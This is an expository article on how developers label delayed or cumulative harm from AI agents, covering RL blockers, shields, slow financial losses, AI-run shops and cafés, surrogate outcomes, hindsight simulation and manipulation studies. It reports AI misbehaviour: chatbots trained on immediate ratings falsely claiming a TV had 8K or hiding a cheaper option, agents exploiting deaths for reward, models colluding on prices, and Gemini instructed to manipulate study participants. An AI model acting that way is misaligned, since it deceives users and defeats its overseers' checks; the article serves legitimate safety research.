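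The researchers also trained agents that received the penalty but were not blocked after the first few hours. In Pong and Road Runner, the penalty was larger than anything the agent could earn in an episode. These agents caused far fewer catastrophes than unsupervised ones, but they never stopped causing them in any of the three games. In Pong, the agent lost what it had learned about the penalty as it went on learning, a problem called catastrophic forgetting, and had to enter the forbidden zone again to relearn it. Even after an agent had mastered the game, its probability of choosing a catastrophic action kept fluctuating between one in a billion and 0.3. Using the labels to block actions therefore worked much better than using them only to penalize the agent.

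Errors in the labels also had a large effect. In Road Runner, an agent can score more by dying at the right moment, because it then repeats part of the first level, where points are easy to earn. An early Blocker stopped the usual version of this trick. After 16 million frames, the agent found another in the top right corner of the screen, and deaths rose almost to the unsupervised rate. Saunders and colleagues spent 20 minutes correcting wrong labels in the 20,000 frames of training data and retrained the Blocker. The average death rate fell from 0.002 to 0.0001 per frame.

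Labelling every step also takes more human time as the agent gets safer. The total is the time per label, multiplied by the number of frames per catastrophe and the number of catastrophes the classifier needs. In Pong, that was 0.8 seconds × 166 × 120, or a little over four hours. If an agent already avoided the forbidden zone and attempted a catastrophe only once in 100,000 frames, collecting the same 120 examples would take 110 days.

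### Finding the action to blame

When a catastrophe is not locally avoidable, someone has to work out which earlier action caused it. Shperberg, Liu and Stone (2022), in *Learning a Shield from Catastrophic Action Effects*, studied agents that keep a list, called a shield, of their catastrophic mistakes. Each entry pairs a situation with an action the agent must never take in that situation again. Several agents can share a shield, so that all of them avoid a mistake one has made. In a small simulated world with lava tiles, ten agents with a shared shield reached the best policy about ten times faster than agents with separate shields.

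A chain of situations, s₁ to sₙ, in which only the last is unsafe, illustrates the problem of blame. In each situation the agent has two possible actions, but both lead to the next situation. A rater who labels the action just before the disaster marks a choice that made no difference. The mistake was the action that led to s₁, because after that nothing could prevent sₙ. Blame is even harder to assign when an action only occasionally leads to disaster.

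Shperberg and colleagues avoid the problem in their experiments by assuming that the agent learns at once whether each action was catastrophic. They suggest two ways to get this information in practice. A developer could run a simulator backwards from the disaster to find the action that made it unavoidable. If disasters are rare enough, experts could investigate each one, as they do after aviation accidents. Both methods have to be reliable, because a shield makes errors permanent. If the investigators blame the wrong action, every agent that shares the list loses a harmless option and can still repeat the real mistake.

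### One label for the whole episode

A designer who labels the whole episode doesn't have to decide which step was to blame. In *Rigorous Agent Evaluation*, Uesato, Kumar and colleagues (2018) gave each episode a 1 if it ended in catastrophic failure and a 0 otherwise. Failure meant hitting a wall for a simulated car and falling over for a simulated humanoid that was supposed to stand. They observe that, for training, this amounts to a penalty of 1 at the final state of a catastrophic trajectory. If p is the probability of failure, the expected penalty for an episode is 1 × p + 0 × (1 − p) = p, so a limit on the expected penalty is also a limit on the failure rate.

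A single label at the end of each episode gives a learning system very little to learn from. The humanoid agent trained for about 300,000 episodes, and by the end it fell in about one episode in 110,000. At that rate, another training run of the same length would yield two or three positive labels. Uesato and colleagues note that methods for keeping expected cost below a limit were designed for costs that agents meet often, rather than for violations caused by rare events.

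In both simulators, the failure also ends the episode. Ending the episode makes sense for a crash, but an agent that manages money can lose a tenth of it and keep trading. If the designer labels every episode that loses more than 10%, a loss of 11% and a loss of 90% get the same label. Harm that appears after the episode ends gets no label.

### Labels that fall from the point of failure

A graded label can show roughly when an episode went wrong without requiring a person to mark every moment. Sa, Stulov and Bhageria (2026), in *ValueFormer*, developed one for a robot that makes sandwiches by placing six ingredients in order. A person marks only the stage at which a failed sandwich went wrong. A formula then gives every sampled video frame a value between 0 and 1, where a higher value means the robot is closer to success:

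v_k = γ^(N−1−k) for k ≤ k_fail

v_k = γ^(N−1−k_fail) × γ^(k−k_fail) for k > k_fail

N is the number of frames, k is the frame's position counting from 0, and γ is 0.99. k_fail is the frame where the failing stage begins, estimated by dividing the episode equally among all six stages. In a successful episode, the first line of the formula applies to every frame and the value rises to 1.

For example, in a 73-second episode with two frames a second, or 146 frames, the robot fails at the fifth ingredient, lettuce. Four of the six stages are complete, so k_fail is 97. The value starts at 0.23, climbs to 0.62 at frame 97 and falls to 0.38 by the end. Until the failure, the curve matches that of a successful episode because the robot is doing the same things. If every frame of a failed episode had a value of 0, the model would learn that placing the first four ingredients correctly is a sign of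 failure.

Sa and colleagues trained the same model on this curve and on four alternatives that all drop to zero after the failure. The model fitted their curve with less than a third of the error of the next best. They scored each version against its own labels, so the lower error shows that their curve is easier to learn, but not that it is more accurate. Their version also separated successful and failed episodes the least, with average predicted values 0.14 apart, compared with 0.25 to 0.31 for the others. They attribute the wider gaps to how the other labels were built. One, for example, depends on the final outcome from the first frame.

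The curve still cannot show a mistake that the robot recovers from, so Sa and colleagues added a yes/no label to mark intervals when something was going wrong. They marked some intervals by hand and took others from records of when a human operator had taken control, much as Saunders and colleagues had used blocking decisions. But the robot's operator did not preview each action and took over only after noticing a problem. The researchers therefore moved the start of each recorded interval 1.5 seconds earlier and excluded the 3.5 seconds before that as ambiguous. When they added the recorded intervals to the hand-marked ones, the share of mistakes the model flagged before the operator reacted rose from 35% to 95%, with no increase in false alarms. The test counted each operator intervention as a mistake, so it left out any mistakes the operator overlooked.

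### A loss of 0.4% a week

These methods all assume that something went wrong at a particular time. That assumption fails if an agent manages someone's savings and falls 0.4% further behind a benchmark, such as an index fund, every week.

If the customer loses 0.4% a week relative to the benchmark, an alarm for any weekly loss above 5% never goes off. The total loss after n weeks is 1 − 0.996ⁿ, which is 9.9% after 26 weeks and 10.3% after 27, so a 10% alarm on the running total goes off in week 27. If nobody acts, the loss reaches 18.8% after a year. But if the designer divides the year into four-week episodes and restarts the total each time, every episode shows a loss of 1.6% and the 10% alarm never goes off.

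The alarm in week 27 shows that the account is in trouble, but the trades that week were no worse than those in the 26 weeks before. The simulator method that Shperberg and colleagues suggest would attribute the breach to week 27 alone, because until then the agent could still have stayed under 10%. A counterfactual test gives a different answer, which depends on when it is applied. At week 27, removing any one of the weeks so far would leave a total loss of 9.9%, so every week was necessary for the breach. At the end of the year, removing any one week would still leave a total loss of 18.5%, so no single week was necessary. For training, it makes more sense to assign each week its own 0.4% loss and keep the yes/no label for the total.

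### Four limits on cost

The usual mathematical model for a running total is a constrained Markov decision process, in which an agent acts step by step and must earn as much reward as it can without exceeding a limit on its costs. Let r_t be the reward at step t and c_t the cost, which here is the share of the customer's starting money lost in week t. The agent has to

maximise E[Σ γᵗ r_t] subject to E[Σ γᵗ c_t] ≤ d

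where E is the average over possible episodes, d is the limit and γ is a discount factor that gives later steps less weight. Designers can also limit each step separately, limit the average of the worst outcomes, or define a failure state that the agent can never leave (an absorbing state). The table applies all four to the slow loss, assuming that every account loses at the same rate.

| Limit | Condition | When the slow loss breaks it |
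|---|---|---|
| Expected running total | E[Σ γᵗ c_t] ≤ 10% | Week 27 if γ = 1; never if γ = 0.95 |
| Each step | c_t ≤ 5% for every t | Never |
| Worst tail | Average total loss in the worst 5% of accounts ≤ 10% | Week 27 |
| Absorbing failure state | Probability of ever reaching a 10% loss ≤ 1% | Week 27 |

Discounting can keep a slow loss below the limit indefinitely. With a weekly discount factor of γ = 0.95, a loss of 0.4% a week adds up to a discounted total of at most 0.4% ÷ (1 − 0.95) = 8%, however long it continues. The agent could lose nearly all the money and stay within a 10% limit. Discounting is common for rewards, but a designer who thinks that a loss next year matters as much as a loss today should not discount the cost total.

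Even without discounting, a limit on the expected total does not distinguish between a policy that loses a tenth of every customer's money and one that ruins one customer in ten and takes nothing from the rest. A tail limit, which caps the average loss among the worst-off 5% of customers, does distinguish them, because under the second policy everyone in that group loses everything and the average is 100%. But if the agent ruins only one customer in 1,000, the worst-off 5% are that customer and 49 who lost nothing, so the average is 2%, well within the limit.

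Limiting tail risk can also make an agent too cautious to be useful. When Shperberg and colleagues tested such a method in the lava world, its agents learned to stand almost still. They made fewer mistakes than the agents with shields but did not reach the goal.

An absorbing failure state can catch a slow loss only if the agent's record of its situation includes the running total as well as today's prices and holdings. The designer then assigns a penalty of 1 when the loss reaches 10% and 0 otherwise, as Uesato and colleagues describe. This threshold distorts the penalty, because a 9.9% loss gets none and a 90% loss gets the same penalty as a 10% loss.

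### Noisy losses

Investment results go up and down, which makes a steady loss hard to recognise. Suppose the weekly result, compared with the benchmark, averages −0.4% and has a standard deviation of 2%. After n weeks, the expected loss is roughly 0.4n%, while chance alone produces a typical deviation of 2√n%. The ratio of the two is 0.2√n, which takes 100 weeks to reach 2, a common threshold for ruling out chance. By then, a third of the money is gone. If the weekly loss were half as large, the wait would be four times as long.

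An alarm that goes off earlier also goes off for harmless agents. The next table compares the losing agent with a harmless one that matches the benchmark on average, assuming weekly results are independent and normally distributed. The figures for the running total are approximate.

| Alarm | Harmless agent sets it off within a year | Losing agent sets it off within a year |
|---|---|---|
| Loss above 5% in one week | 28% | 43% |
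| Running loss above 10% | About 40% | About 85% |

The weekly alarm fires mostly because of bad luck. The running total separates the two agents better, though not well enough to serve as a label by itself. If one agent in ten is really losing money, only about a fifth of the agents that set off the 10% alarm will be among them.

Pooling accounts managed by the same agent can reveal a loss sooner. If the agent manages 25 similar accounts with independent noise, averaging them cuts the noise to a fifth. The loss then reaches two standard errors after four weeks, when 1.6% of the money is gone. The label would apply to the agent's policy, since no single account would show a clear loss. Pooling helps much less if the agent buys the same shares for everyone, because all the accounts then have good and bad weeks at the same time.

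### Businesses run by AI agents

Several experiments have put AI agents in charge of small businesses, where the bank balance is a running total. In the first phase of Anthropic's *Project Vend*, an AI agent based on Claude Sonnet 3.7 ran a small shop in the company's San Francisco office for about a month. It sold goods below cost, let customers talk it into discounts, and gave away items ranging from a bag of chips to a tungsten cube. An employee questioned the point of a 25% staff discount when nearly all the customers were staff. The agent announced that it would end discount codes, but was offering them again within days.

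A human shopkeeper might reasonably grant any one of those discounts, so a rater who sees one sale at a time would find little to flag. The shop's net worth fell from $1,000 to under $800, according to Ground News' *Here's What Happened when AI Was Put in Charge*. Part of the loss was gradual, but the steepest drop came when the agent bought a large batch of metal cubes, which it later sold for less than it had paid.

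Anthropic's *Project Vend* (2025) covers the second phase, in which newer models and better tools largely eliminated weeks with a negative profit margin. Anthropic also added a second AI agent as manager. Discounts fell by about 80% and giveaways by half, but the manager tripled the number of refunds and doubled the number of store credits, both of which gave up the revenue entirely. A rater who labelled only discounts would have recorded a large improvement, while a running total would include all four kinds of loss.

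An incident database may use a much larger unit. OECD's *AI-Run Vending Machines Suffer Financial Losses and Manipulation in Real-World Trials* (2025) records the whole project as a single entry, with more than $1,000 in losses across offices and newsrooms. This entry is enough for counting incidents, but a developer could not use it to decide which sales to train against.

Andon Labs, Anthropic's partner in the project, opened a café in Stockholm in April 2026 with a Gemini-based agent called Mona as manager. Nextgov/FCW's *Meet Mona, the AI Who Runs a Stockholm Coffee Shop* (2026) reported that after less than three months, 18,486 of the original 300,000 kronor remained, a loss of 93.8%. The loss averaged more than 3,000 kronor a day. But according to Daily Sabah's *Meet Mona*, much of the money had gone on one-time setup costs, so the average overstates the loss on a normal day. On the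 day Nextgov visited, the café lost another 715 kronor.

Judgments of the café also depended on when people looked and what they counted. PYMNTS's *Andon Labs Handed an AI a Café and Business Boomed* based its headline on the first 14 days, when the café took in more than $4,000 before costs. By November, the café made fewer than ten sales on most days, and on many of them the cost of running the AI model equalled or exceeded the takings (Tuutti, 2026, *Mona, the AI running a Stockholm café, still can’t turn a profit*). Of these cases, this is the closest to the slow-loss example, and a total that left out the cost of the model would miss much of the loss.

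Landymore (2026), in *Researchers Put Google Gemini in Charge of an Entire Coffee Shop*, reports that the agent Mona ordered 3,000 rubber gloves, 6,000 napkins and canned tomatoes that no dish on the menu used. Hanna Petersson of Andon Labs suspected that Mona forgot earlier orders once they no longer fitted into its context window, the amount of text a model can consider at once. A rater who checks orders one at a time would also struggle to spot the waste, because one box of gloves is a normal purchase for a café.

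Andon Labs also tests agents in simulation. Epoch AI's *Vending-Bench 2* describes a test in which each model runs a simulated vending machine business for a year. The score is the final bank balance, averaged over five runs, so four good runs can hide a disastrous one. The balance also doesn't show how the agent made the money. In a competitive version of the test, Claude Opus 5 finished with the highest average balance, $11,182, but the models had also begun to coordinate their prices by email (Vending Times' *AI models collude, break deals in simulated vending competition* (2026)).

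*AI Agents Ran 15 Real Businesses for 77 Hours* (Faisal, 2026) reports on Andon Labs' latest test, in which three leading models each started five real businesses with no human help and $1,000 per business. All 15 businesses had lost money after 77 hours. GPT-6.2 Astra came first, with an average loss of $89 per business and no sales. That 8.9% loss would not set off an alarm set at 10%, and ranking by smallest loss favoured the agent that did least, which behaved much like the agents that stood still to avoid lava.

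All these losses are measured against the agent's starting balance, while the slow-loss example uses a benchmark. New businesses often lose money at first under human managers too. To find out how much of a loss to blame on the agent, Andon Labs would need to give human managers the same budget and time.

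## Labelling harm that appears months later

A user who borrows money on an assistant's advice may not miss a payment for half a year. To label that conversation, a developer can wait for the outcome, predict it from something that happens sooner, or simulate it. Waiting gives the most accurate labels, but they may arrive after the developer has replaced the model. Prediction and simulation are faster, but they rely on assumptions that the developer often cannot check until the real outcome is known.

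### Waiting for the outcome

An outcome window is the time a developer allows for harm to appear before labelling a case. With a 12-month window, a conversation without visible harm gets its final label a year later. Until then the case is censored, because nobody knows whether harm will appear.

Banks have long experience with late outcomes. *Definition of Default*, part of a bank regulator's rulebook, treats a borrower as in default if the bank thinks the borrower is unlikely to pay in full unless the bank takes a step such as selling the collateral, or if the borrower is more than 90 days late on any material debt to the bank. The Basel standards, published by the Bank for International Settlements (BIS), also refer to claims more than 90 days past due.

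The 90-day test is slow. A customer who never makes any of a loan's monthly payments is late after a month and in default after about four, so a bank that labelled its loans three months after issuing them would find no defaults by this test, however reckless its lending. The other test can be faster, because staff can act on the news that a customer has lost their job, but it relies on a forecast. The European rules in *Capital Requirements* also let regulators replace the 90 days with 180 for some loans, including those secured on homes, so a homeowner who is 120 days late could be in default under one regulator and not under another.

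Insurers have to estimate harm that nobody has reported yet. At the end of the year, some customers have had accidents but have not yet made a claim, and the insurer must keep money in reserve for them. Actuaries estimate the number of these claims from how quickly claims arrived in earlier years.

The same calculation works for complaints about an AI system. Let F(t) be the share of all eventual complaints that arrive within t months, estimated from earlier models, and let n(t) be the number received by then. The estimated total is n(t) ÷ F(t). If half of all complaints arrive within three months, 30 complaints at three months imply a total of about 60. The table applies this formula to four models, each with 1,000 users who all started on the day of release.

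| Time since release | Complaints so far | Share expected by now | Estimated total | Standard error |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 month | 12 | 20% | 60 | 15 |
| 3 months | 30 | 50% | 60 | 8 |
| 6 months | 48 | 80% | 60 | 4 |
| 12 months | 60 | 100% | 60 | 0 |

All four models eventually lead to the same number of complaints. But if the developer labels every user who has not yet complained as unharmed, the newest model looks five times safer than the oldest. For the three-month-old model, this produces 30 false negatives, half of all its harmful cases. Any comparison that uses these labels will favour a recent replacement over an older model, because fewer of the complaints about the replacement have arrived.

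The developer cannot tell from the estimate which of the 970 silent users of the three-month-old model will complain later. Each has about a 3% chance of doing so (30 ÷ 970), which the developer could use as a graded label. Alternatively, the developer could leave out every user whose window is still open, including those who have already complained. Dropping only the silent users inflates the base rate. Pooling the 12-month and three-month models this way gives 90 harmful cases among 1,030 users, or 8.7%, when the true rate is 6%.

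The standard errors are valid only if complaints about the new model arrive as quickly as those about earlier models. Suppose the new model is better at reassuring people, so they take longer to notice bad advice and only a quarter of complaints arrive within three months. Then 30 complaints at three months mean 120 in the end, twice the estimate. If the company has instead added a complaint button, three quarters might arrive by then, and 30 complaints would mean 40 in the end.

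The developer can check for a change in timing. Under the old pattern, 12 of the first 30 complaints arrive in the first month, so only five that month would be a warning. But if the model delays only the later complaints, the early ones look normal. Some users also never connect their losses with the assistant and so never complain, which means complaints are still a proxy for harm after the window has closed.

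### Prentice's condition

A surrogate outcome is an early outcome used to predict a later one. Cancer researchers use tumour size to predict survival. A developer of a financial assistant might use missed payments in the first three months to predict bankruptcy within five years.

In 1989, the statistician Ross Prentice set out a condition for a valid surrogate. Among people with the same surrogate outcome, knowing who received the treatment must give no further information about the final outcome. Athey, Chetty and colleagues (2025), in *The Surrogate Index*, write the condition as

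W ⊥⊥ Y | S, X

W is the treatment (here, whether a person used the assistant), Y is the late outcome, S is the surrogate, and X is what the developer knew about the person beforehand, such as income. The symbol ⊥⊥ means "is independent of", and the bar means "given". For example, if two people have the same income and the same payment record at three months, but only one of them used the assistant, Prentice's condition requires them to have the same chance of bankruptcy.

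*Nonparametric Jackknife Instrumental Variable Estimation and Confounding Robust Surrogate Indices* (2024) separates the condition into two restrictions. First, the treatment must affect the late outcome only through the surrogate. This fails if the assistant also persuades people to spend their savings, which payment records do not show. Second, no unrecorded factor may influence both the surrogate and the late outcome. This fails if insecure work causes both missed payments and bankruptcies, and the developer has no data on people's jobs.

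### Combining several surrogates

Athey and colleagues combine many early outcomes into one prediction, the surrogate index, because together they are more likely to capture the treatment's whole effect. The method needs older records of early and late outcomes, which don't show who received the treatment, and a recent experiment that records the treatment and the early outcomes but not the late ones.

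The analyst first uses the older records to predict the late outcome from the early ones:

μ(s, x) = E[Y | S = s, X = x]

The analyst then calculates μ for everyone in the experiment and subtracts the control group's average from the treated group's. Suppose each missed payment in the older records goes with a chance of bankruptcy that is 4 percentage points higher, and the assistant adds an average of half a missed payment per user in the experiment. The estimated effect of the assistant is then a 2 percentage point increase in the chance of bankruptcy.

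This estimate also requires comparability: early and late outcomes must be related in the same way in both datasets. Athey and colleagues show that researchers cannot test the assumptions with these datasets, because neither records both the treatment and the late outcome for the same person. *The Proximal Surrogate Index* (2026) proposes a version of the method for cases with unrecorded common causes.

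Athey and colleagues tested the index on a Californian job-training programme from the 1980s with nine years of results. They set aside the long-term results for one site, Riverside, and tried to estimate them from early results there and records from three other sites. The programme had raised employment in Riverside by an average of 6.4 percentage points over the nine years. The average effect over the first six quarters was 11.7 points, nearly twice the long-term figure, because the benefit later faded. The surrogate index gave an estimate of 6.1 points using the same six quarters, but only 1.1 points using one quarter of data.

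Athey and colleagues had the full results, so they could also test the assumptions. At six quarters, they found no sign that Prentice's condition failed, but comparability did fail. The estimate from the index was still close to the correct one. Without Prentice's condition, the same data were consistent with anything from an 18.6-point fall in employment to a 12.4-point rise, so an analyst with only the early data would have needed that assumption to tell whether the programme raised or lowered employment.

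Bernard, Lee and Wang (2023), in *Estimating long-term treatment effects without long-term outcome data*, repeated this kind of test on nine trials in development economics that lasted 5 to 20 years. On average, the index underestimated positive effects by 0.05 standard deviations, which they suggest is partly due to missing surrogates. The trials tested programmes meant to help, but missing surrogates could hide harm in the same way and so produce false negatives. Bernard and colleagues did not find that the bias depended on how accurately the index predicted late outcomes in the older records, so a developer cannot treat a good fit in those records as evidence that the estimate is sound.

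The estimates also look more certain than they are. In the nine trials, the standard errors from the index were on average 52% of those from the real long-term outcomes, but the index's standard errors don't account for the chance that the assumptions are wrong.

### The Cardiac Arrhythmia Suppression Trial

After a heart attack, some patients have extra heartbeats that start in the lower chambers of the heart. These patients are more likely to die suddenly, so doctors expected drugs that suppress the extra beats to save lives. The Cardiac Arrhythmia Suppression Trial tested this idea on patients whose extra beats the drugs could suppress, so the treatment worked in all of them if suppression is used as a surrogate for survival.

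The researchers stopped giving two of the drugs, encainide and flecainide, because too many patients were dying. After an average of ten months, 63 of 755 patients on these drugs (8.3%) had died, compared with 26 of 743 on placebo (3.5%), according to NEJM Journal Watch's *Final report CAST study* (1991). Arrhythmia, which the drugs were meant to prevent, killed 43 patients on the drugs and 16 on placebo.

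Prentice's condition failed because the drugs raised the risk of death by some route other than the extra beats. The researchers did not know the route. Adding more surrogates might not have helped, because non-fatal problems such as fainting, heart failure, repeat heart attacks and dangerous heart rhythms were about equally common in both groups. A label based on all of these problems would have missed a treatment that more than doubled the death rate.

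A financial assistant could make missed payments a misleading surrogate for later harm by helping users take out new loans to cover old payments. Missed payments would fall while debts grew. Training the assistant to reduce missed payments could teach it to do this.

### How often early results mislead

Online platforms have more experience than AI developers with measuring delayed effects. *Evaluating for the Long Term* (Sigerson, Cunningham and colleagues, 2026) reports what 26 experts from 15 platforms and four universities agreed on at a workshop. Platforms typically run experiments for three days to three months, but they care about results over quarters or years. The experts generally thought that early and late effects rarely point in opposite directions. In 95% of 200 experiments at Netflix, the decision on whether to launch a change was the same after two weeks as after two months.

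The experts also found it hard to improve on the simplest surrogate, an early measurement of the same outcome. But a surrogate index can do better in some cases. *Targeting for long-term outcomes* (2020) found that, after the first month, estimates from an index were indistinguishable from those based on actual 18-month revenue. A policy chosen to maximise revenue over the first one to six months did not detectably beat the existing policy.

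The exceptions, where short-term and long-term results differ, matter more for catastrophe labels than for ordinary product decisions. Facebook removed some of its quality filters, including clickbait filters, for a random group of users. After a month, these users were more active than others by most measures, but after two years they were less active. With a one-month outcome window, Facebook would have labelled the change an improvement.

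An early result can also show the direction of an effect correctly but get its size wrong. At Pandora, a music service, the effects of playing more adverts could be more than twice as large after a year as after two months. A harm that is at half the severity threshold after two months could exceed it after a year.

Developers also have few long-term records of harmful changes. Sigerson and colleagues explain that teams tend to stop experiments with very bad early results, so most of the evidence on surrogates comes from changes that looked good or neutral. They also found general agreement that a surrogate works well only for the kinds of changes it was based on. An index based on experiments with notifications may mislead a team that is changing how posts are ranked, and a new AI model may differ from its predecessor even more than those two kinds of changes differ from each other.

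People can also game a surrogate once they know what it is. One of the experts described a team that finds a link between activity on day 7 and activity on day 60, then sends users a notification every seven days. This raises activity on day 7 but breaks its link to activity on day 60. Athey and colleagues give a similar example from advertising, where clicks predict sales until someone writes a clickbait advert. They recommend also measuring how long people stay on the seller's website. Sigerson and colleagues conclude that there is no substitute for a well-run long-term experiment, even for checking a surrogate.

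### Simulating the outcome

Developers often train chatbots on ratings that people give at the end of a conversation. If the user still has to act on the advice, the rating depends on a forecast of the outcome, which the chatbot has just influenced. In *RLHS* (reinforcement learning from hindsight simulation), Liang, Hu and colleagues (2025) propose showing raters a simulated outcome before they give a rating.

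They distinguish two ways of valuing a conversation, which in slightly simplified notation are

foresight value = E[U(s, z)], with s drawn from the user's beliefs

hindsight value = E[U(s, z)], with s drawn from the simulator's predictions

Here s is the state of the world, such as whether a television has the resolution a customer needs. z is the user's state of mind after the conversation, which determines what the user does next, and U is the resulting utility. The formulas differ only in where s comes from. A chatbot can raise the foresight value by giving better advice or by making the user too optimistic. Optimism does not directly raise the hindsight value, because the developer can keep the conversation out of the simulator's prompt.

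Liang and colleagues tested the idea in a simulated marketplace. A customer who needs a certain feature can buy one of three items or nothing. The chatbot can see a table of each item's features, but the customer has to ask. In one example, the customer wants the cheapest television with 8K resolution. Options A and C both have it, and cost $1,860 and $1,438. Option B costs $1,010, but its resolution isn't listed. A chatbot trained on immediate ratings told the customer that B had 8K resolution, and the customer bought it. A chatbot trained with hindsight recommended C.

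The researchers gave each purchase a true utility. Buying nothing scores 0, and buying an item that does not meet the requirement scores −1. Otherwise, the score is the lowest price of any suitable item divided by the price the customer paid. Option C therefore scores 1, and option A scores 1,438 ÷ 1,860, or 0.77.

To collect training data, Liang and colleagues used a language model, Llama-3.1-70B, to simulate a customer. It talked to chatbots from two shops, decided what to buy, and rated which shop gave better service. In the immediate version, it compared the shops straight after the conversations. In the hindsight version, it was first told whether its purchase met the requirement. They then trained smaller models on 10,000 of these comparisons. The table shows results for one of them, Llama-2-7b.

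| Training | Satisfaction (−1 to 1) | True utility |
|---|---|---|
| Immediate ratings | 0.97 | −0.71 |
| Hindsight, large simulator | 0.41 | 0.18 |
| Hindsight, small simulator | 0.49 | 0.12 |

During training on immediate ratings, average satisfaction rose steadily to almost the top of the scale, while average true utility fell to −0.71. Only an unsuitable purchase scores below zero, so at least 71% of customers bought something that did not meet their requirement.

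Liang and colleagues then ran the test with 200 people, using a different small model, Llama-3-8b. Each person shopped with one of two chatbots and rated it before and after learning whether the purchase met the requirement.

| | Trained on immediate ratings | Trained with hindsight |
|---|---|---|
| Rating before the outcome (1 to 5) | 3.74 | 3.69 |
| Rating after the outcome (1 to 5) | 2.65 | 3.71 |
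| True utility | −0.16 | 0.43 |
| Regret rate | 64% | 23% |

The immediate ratings were nearly identical, so a developer who had only those ratings could not have told the two chatbots apart. But the study took each person about five minutes, and the "future" was a single fact that the researchers already knew. The study shows that raters judge better once they know a hidden fact, but it does not test whether a simulator can predict harm that takes months to develop.

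The evidence that the simulated customer behaves like a real one is also limited. In a separate study, it preferred the same shop as the majority of 30 people in all ten scenarios. A perfect score on so few scenarios is consistent with a true agreement rate of about 75%.

### When the simulator is wrong

Liang and colleagues argue that an inaccurate simulator need not give the chatbot an incentive to distort outcomes, because the simulator's errors do not depend on what the chatbot tells the user. Their results with a small simulator support part of this argument. This simulator was the chatbot's own underlying model and predicted outcomes less accurately than the large one, but true utility still rose from −0.71 to 0.12.

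A weak simulator is not the same as a biased one, however, and the researchers did not test a deliberately biased one. Let a be the user's action and e(a) the simulator's error for that action. The outcome that the rater sees is worth

U(a) + e(a)

If the simulator's errors have the same average for every action, they do not change which action looks best on average. But if the simulator makes one action look better than it is, the chatbot gains by steering users towards it.

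Suppose a simulator looks six months ahead, and the main cost of a loan falls due after a year. Borrowing to invest has a true utility of −1 but a simulated utility of 0.5, while paying off an old debt has a true and simulated utility of 0.3. A chatbot trained on these simulations learns to recommend borrowing. If an honest description of the loan would put users off, lying about it also increases the chatbot's reward. Hindsight simulation removes the reward for making users too optimistic about a given action, but it can still reward deception that leads users to an action the simulator overrates.

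A simulator can also reward a chatbot for hiding information. In a failure case that Liang and colleagues report, a customer wants the cheapest dishwasher with adjustable racks. Two models have them, at $950 and $770, but the chatbot mentions only the $950 one. The customer buys it and later learns that it has adjustable racks. The true utility is 770 ÷ 950, or 0.81, but the customer has no reason to complain because the simulation covers only the item bought. To detect this loss, the simulator would have to show what the alternatives offered, much as a counterfactual definition of harm requires a baseline.

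Labelling slow harms requires long simulations. Liang and colleagues prove that, as N grows, the judgment of a rater who sees N steps of the future approaches that of a rater who sees all of it. How quickly it does so depends on the discount factor γ, because the share of the possible discounted total that lies beyond step N is γ^(N+1). A simulation of 50 weekly steps leaves out about 0.5% of that total if γ = 0.9, but about 60% if γ = 0.99, which suits a developer who cares about harm a year away.

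*Long-term Measurements* (Mitchell, Agarwal and colleagues, 2026) points out that most simulations of chatbot users cover only a few conversations, and that longer ones tend to drift into unrealistic scenarios. Simulated users can also be stereotypes of the groups they represent, and they cannot reveal risks absent from the simulator's training data. For example, a simulator trained on what most doctors believed before the arrhythmia trial would probably have predicted that the drugs saved lives.

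### Following real users for longer

Mitchell and colleagues, several of whom work at Google, propose measuring how people change as they use chatbots, but their paper reports no experiment of its own. They would treat the chatbot as an intervention, like a drug in a trial. Researchers would give users validated psychological questionnaires at intervals, covering outcomes such as loneliness, dependence and well-being, and compare the answers with records of the conversations.

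One example is a user who shows signs of depression ten times. If this happens in a single conversation, the user may be curious about the subject, but if it happens over ten weekly conversations, the user may be at higher risk. The amount of text could be the same in both cases, so a rater needs the dates as well as the transcripts.

Mitchell and colleagues also want to estimate psychological measures directly from what users write, look for points where a decline speeds up, and use the results in training. They warn that such estimates are weak unless researchers validate them properly. A label based on text alone would be a false negative for a depressed user who never mentions feeling low.

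The listed controlled studies lasted between three and twelve weeks, including a four-week trial of ChatGPT use. Any participant who would have come to harm after six months was therefore censored, meaning that the study ended before the harm appeared. Longer studies would lose more participants, which lowers the measured rate of harm if harmed users are more likely to leave. Suppose ten of 100 users come to harm, and five of them drop out along with nine of the other 90. The rate of harm among the remaining 86 is 5.8% instead of 10%. Records of ordinary use avoid some of these problems and can cover much longer periods, but companies own most of these records, and without random assignment the data cannot show that the chatbot caused the harm.

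Platforms combine random assignment with long observation by running holdouts, in which a company keeps a small random group of users on a different version of its product. Facebook ran one for two years without some quality filters. An AI company could keep some users on an older model, or delay a feature such as memory between conversations, and compare outcomes after a year. Even a few such experiments would let it check its surrogates and simulations against real outcomes.

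The company would probably update its models several times during that year, though, so a long experiment would measure the combined effect of all the updates. Sigerson and colleagues list this as an open problem. The company might learn that the updates together had harmed users without learning which one to reverse.

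## Labelling manipulation and dependence in conversations

A chatbot can talk a user into a bad decision without saying anything false, so a rater who checks its replies for errors may miss the harm. A developer can label such a conversation by the model's tactics, the change in the user's beliefs or behaviour, or the user's own later judgement, but these three methods often produce different labels.

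### Process harm and outcome harm

*Evaluating Language Models for Harmful Manipulation* (Akbulut, Elasmar and colleagues, 2026) describes how Google DeepMind tests models for manipulation. It defines persuasion as any influence aimed at changing what a person believes or does. Rational persuasion offers facts and reasons that the person can weigh. Manipulation gets around the person's ability to reason, for instance by exploiting a bias or misrepresenting information.

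On this definition, manipulation always involves process harm, because it undermines the person's ability to decide for themselves. It causes outcome harm only if it works and the new belief or action is bad for the person. A chatbot that frightens a smoker into quitting with invented statistics does process harm, even if the smoker lives longer as a result. Honest, well-argued advice that turns out badly causes outcome harm without process harm.

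Akbulut and colleagues give several reasons for measuring both a model's manipulative tactics and their effects on users. Before release, a developer can reliably observe what the model does, but not what will happen to its users. An attempt at manipulation can wrong a person even if it fails. Whether it succeeds depends on the person as well as the model, so measuring its effect requires testing with people. Measuring both could also show whether tactics predict effects. If they do, developers could count tactics before release as a proxy for effects.

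### Nine experiments with 10,101 people

Akbulut and colleagues ran nine studies to find out whether tactics predict effects. Each study covered one combination of country (the UK, the US or India) and domain (public policy, finance or health). The 10,101 participants came from crowd-working platforms. Each participant gave an opinion on a scale from 0 to 100, learned more about the topic, gave the opinion again, and then had a chance to act on it.

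About a third of participants, the control group, learned about the topic from static cards. The rest chatted with Gemini 3 Pro for at least five exchanges. The cards, like the chats, favoured one option. In both versions of the chat, the model had a covert goal, such as winning support for a policy. The researchers told it not to deceive the participant or invent misinformation in one version, and to pursue the goal with specific manipulative tactics in the other.

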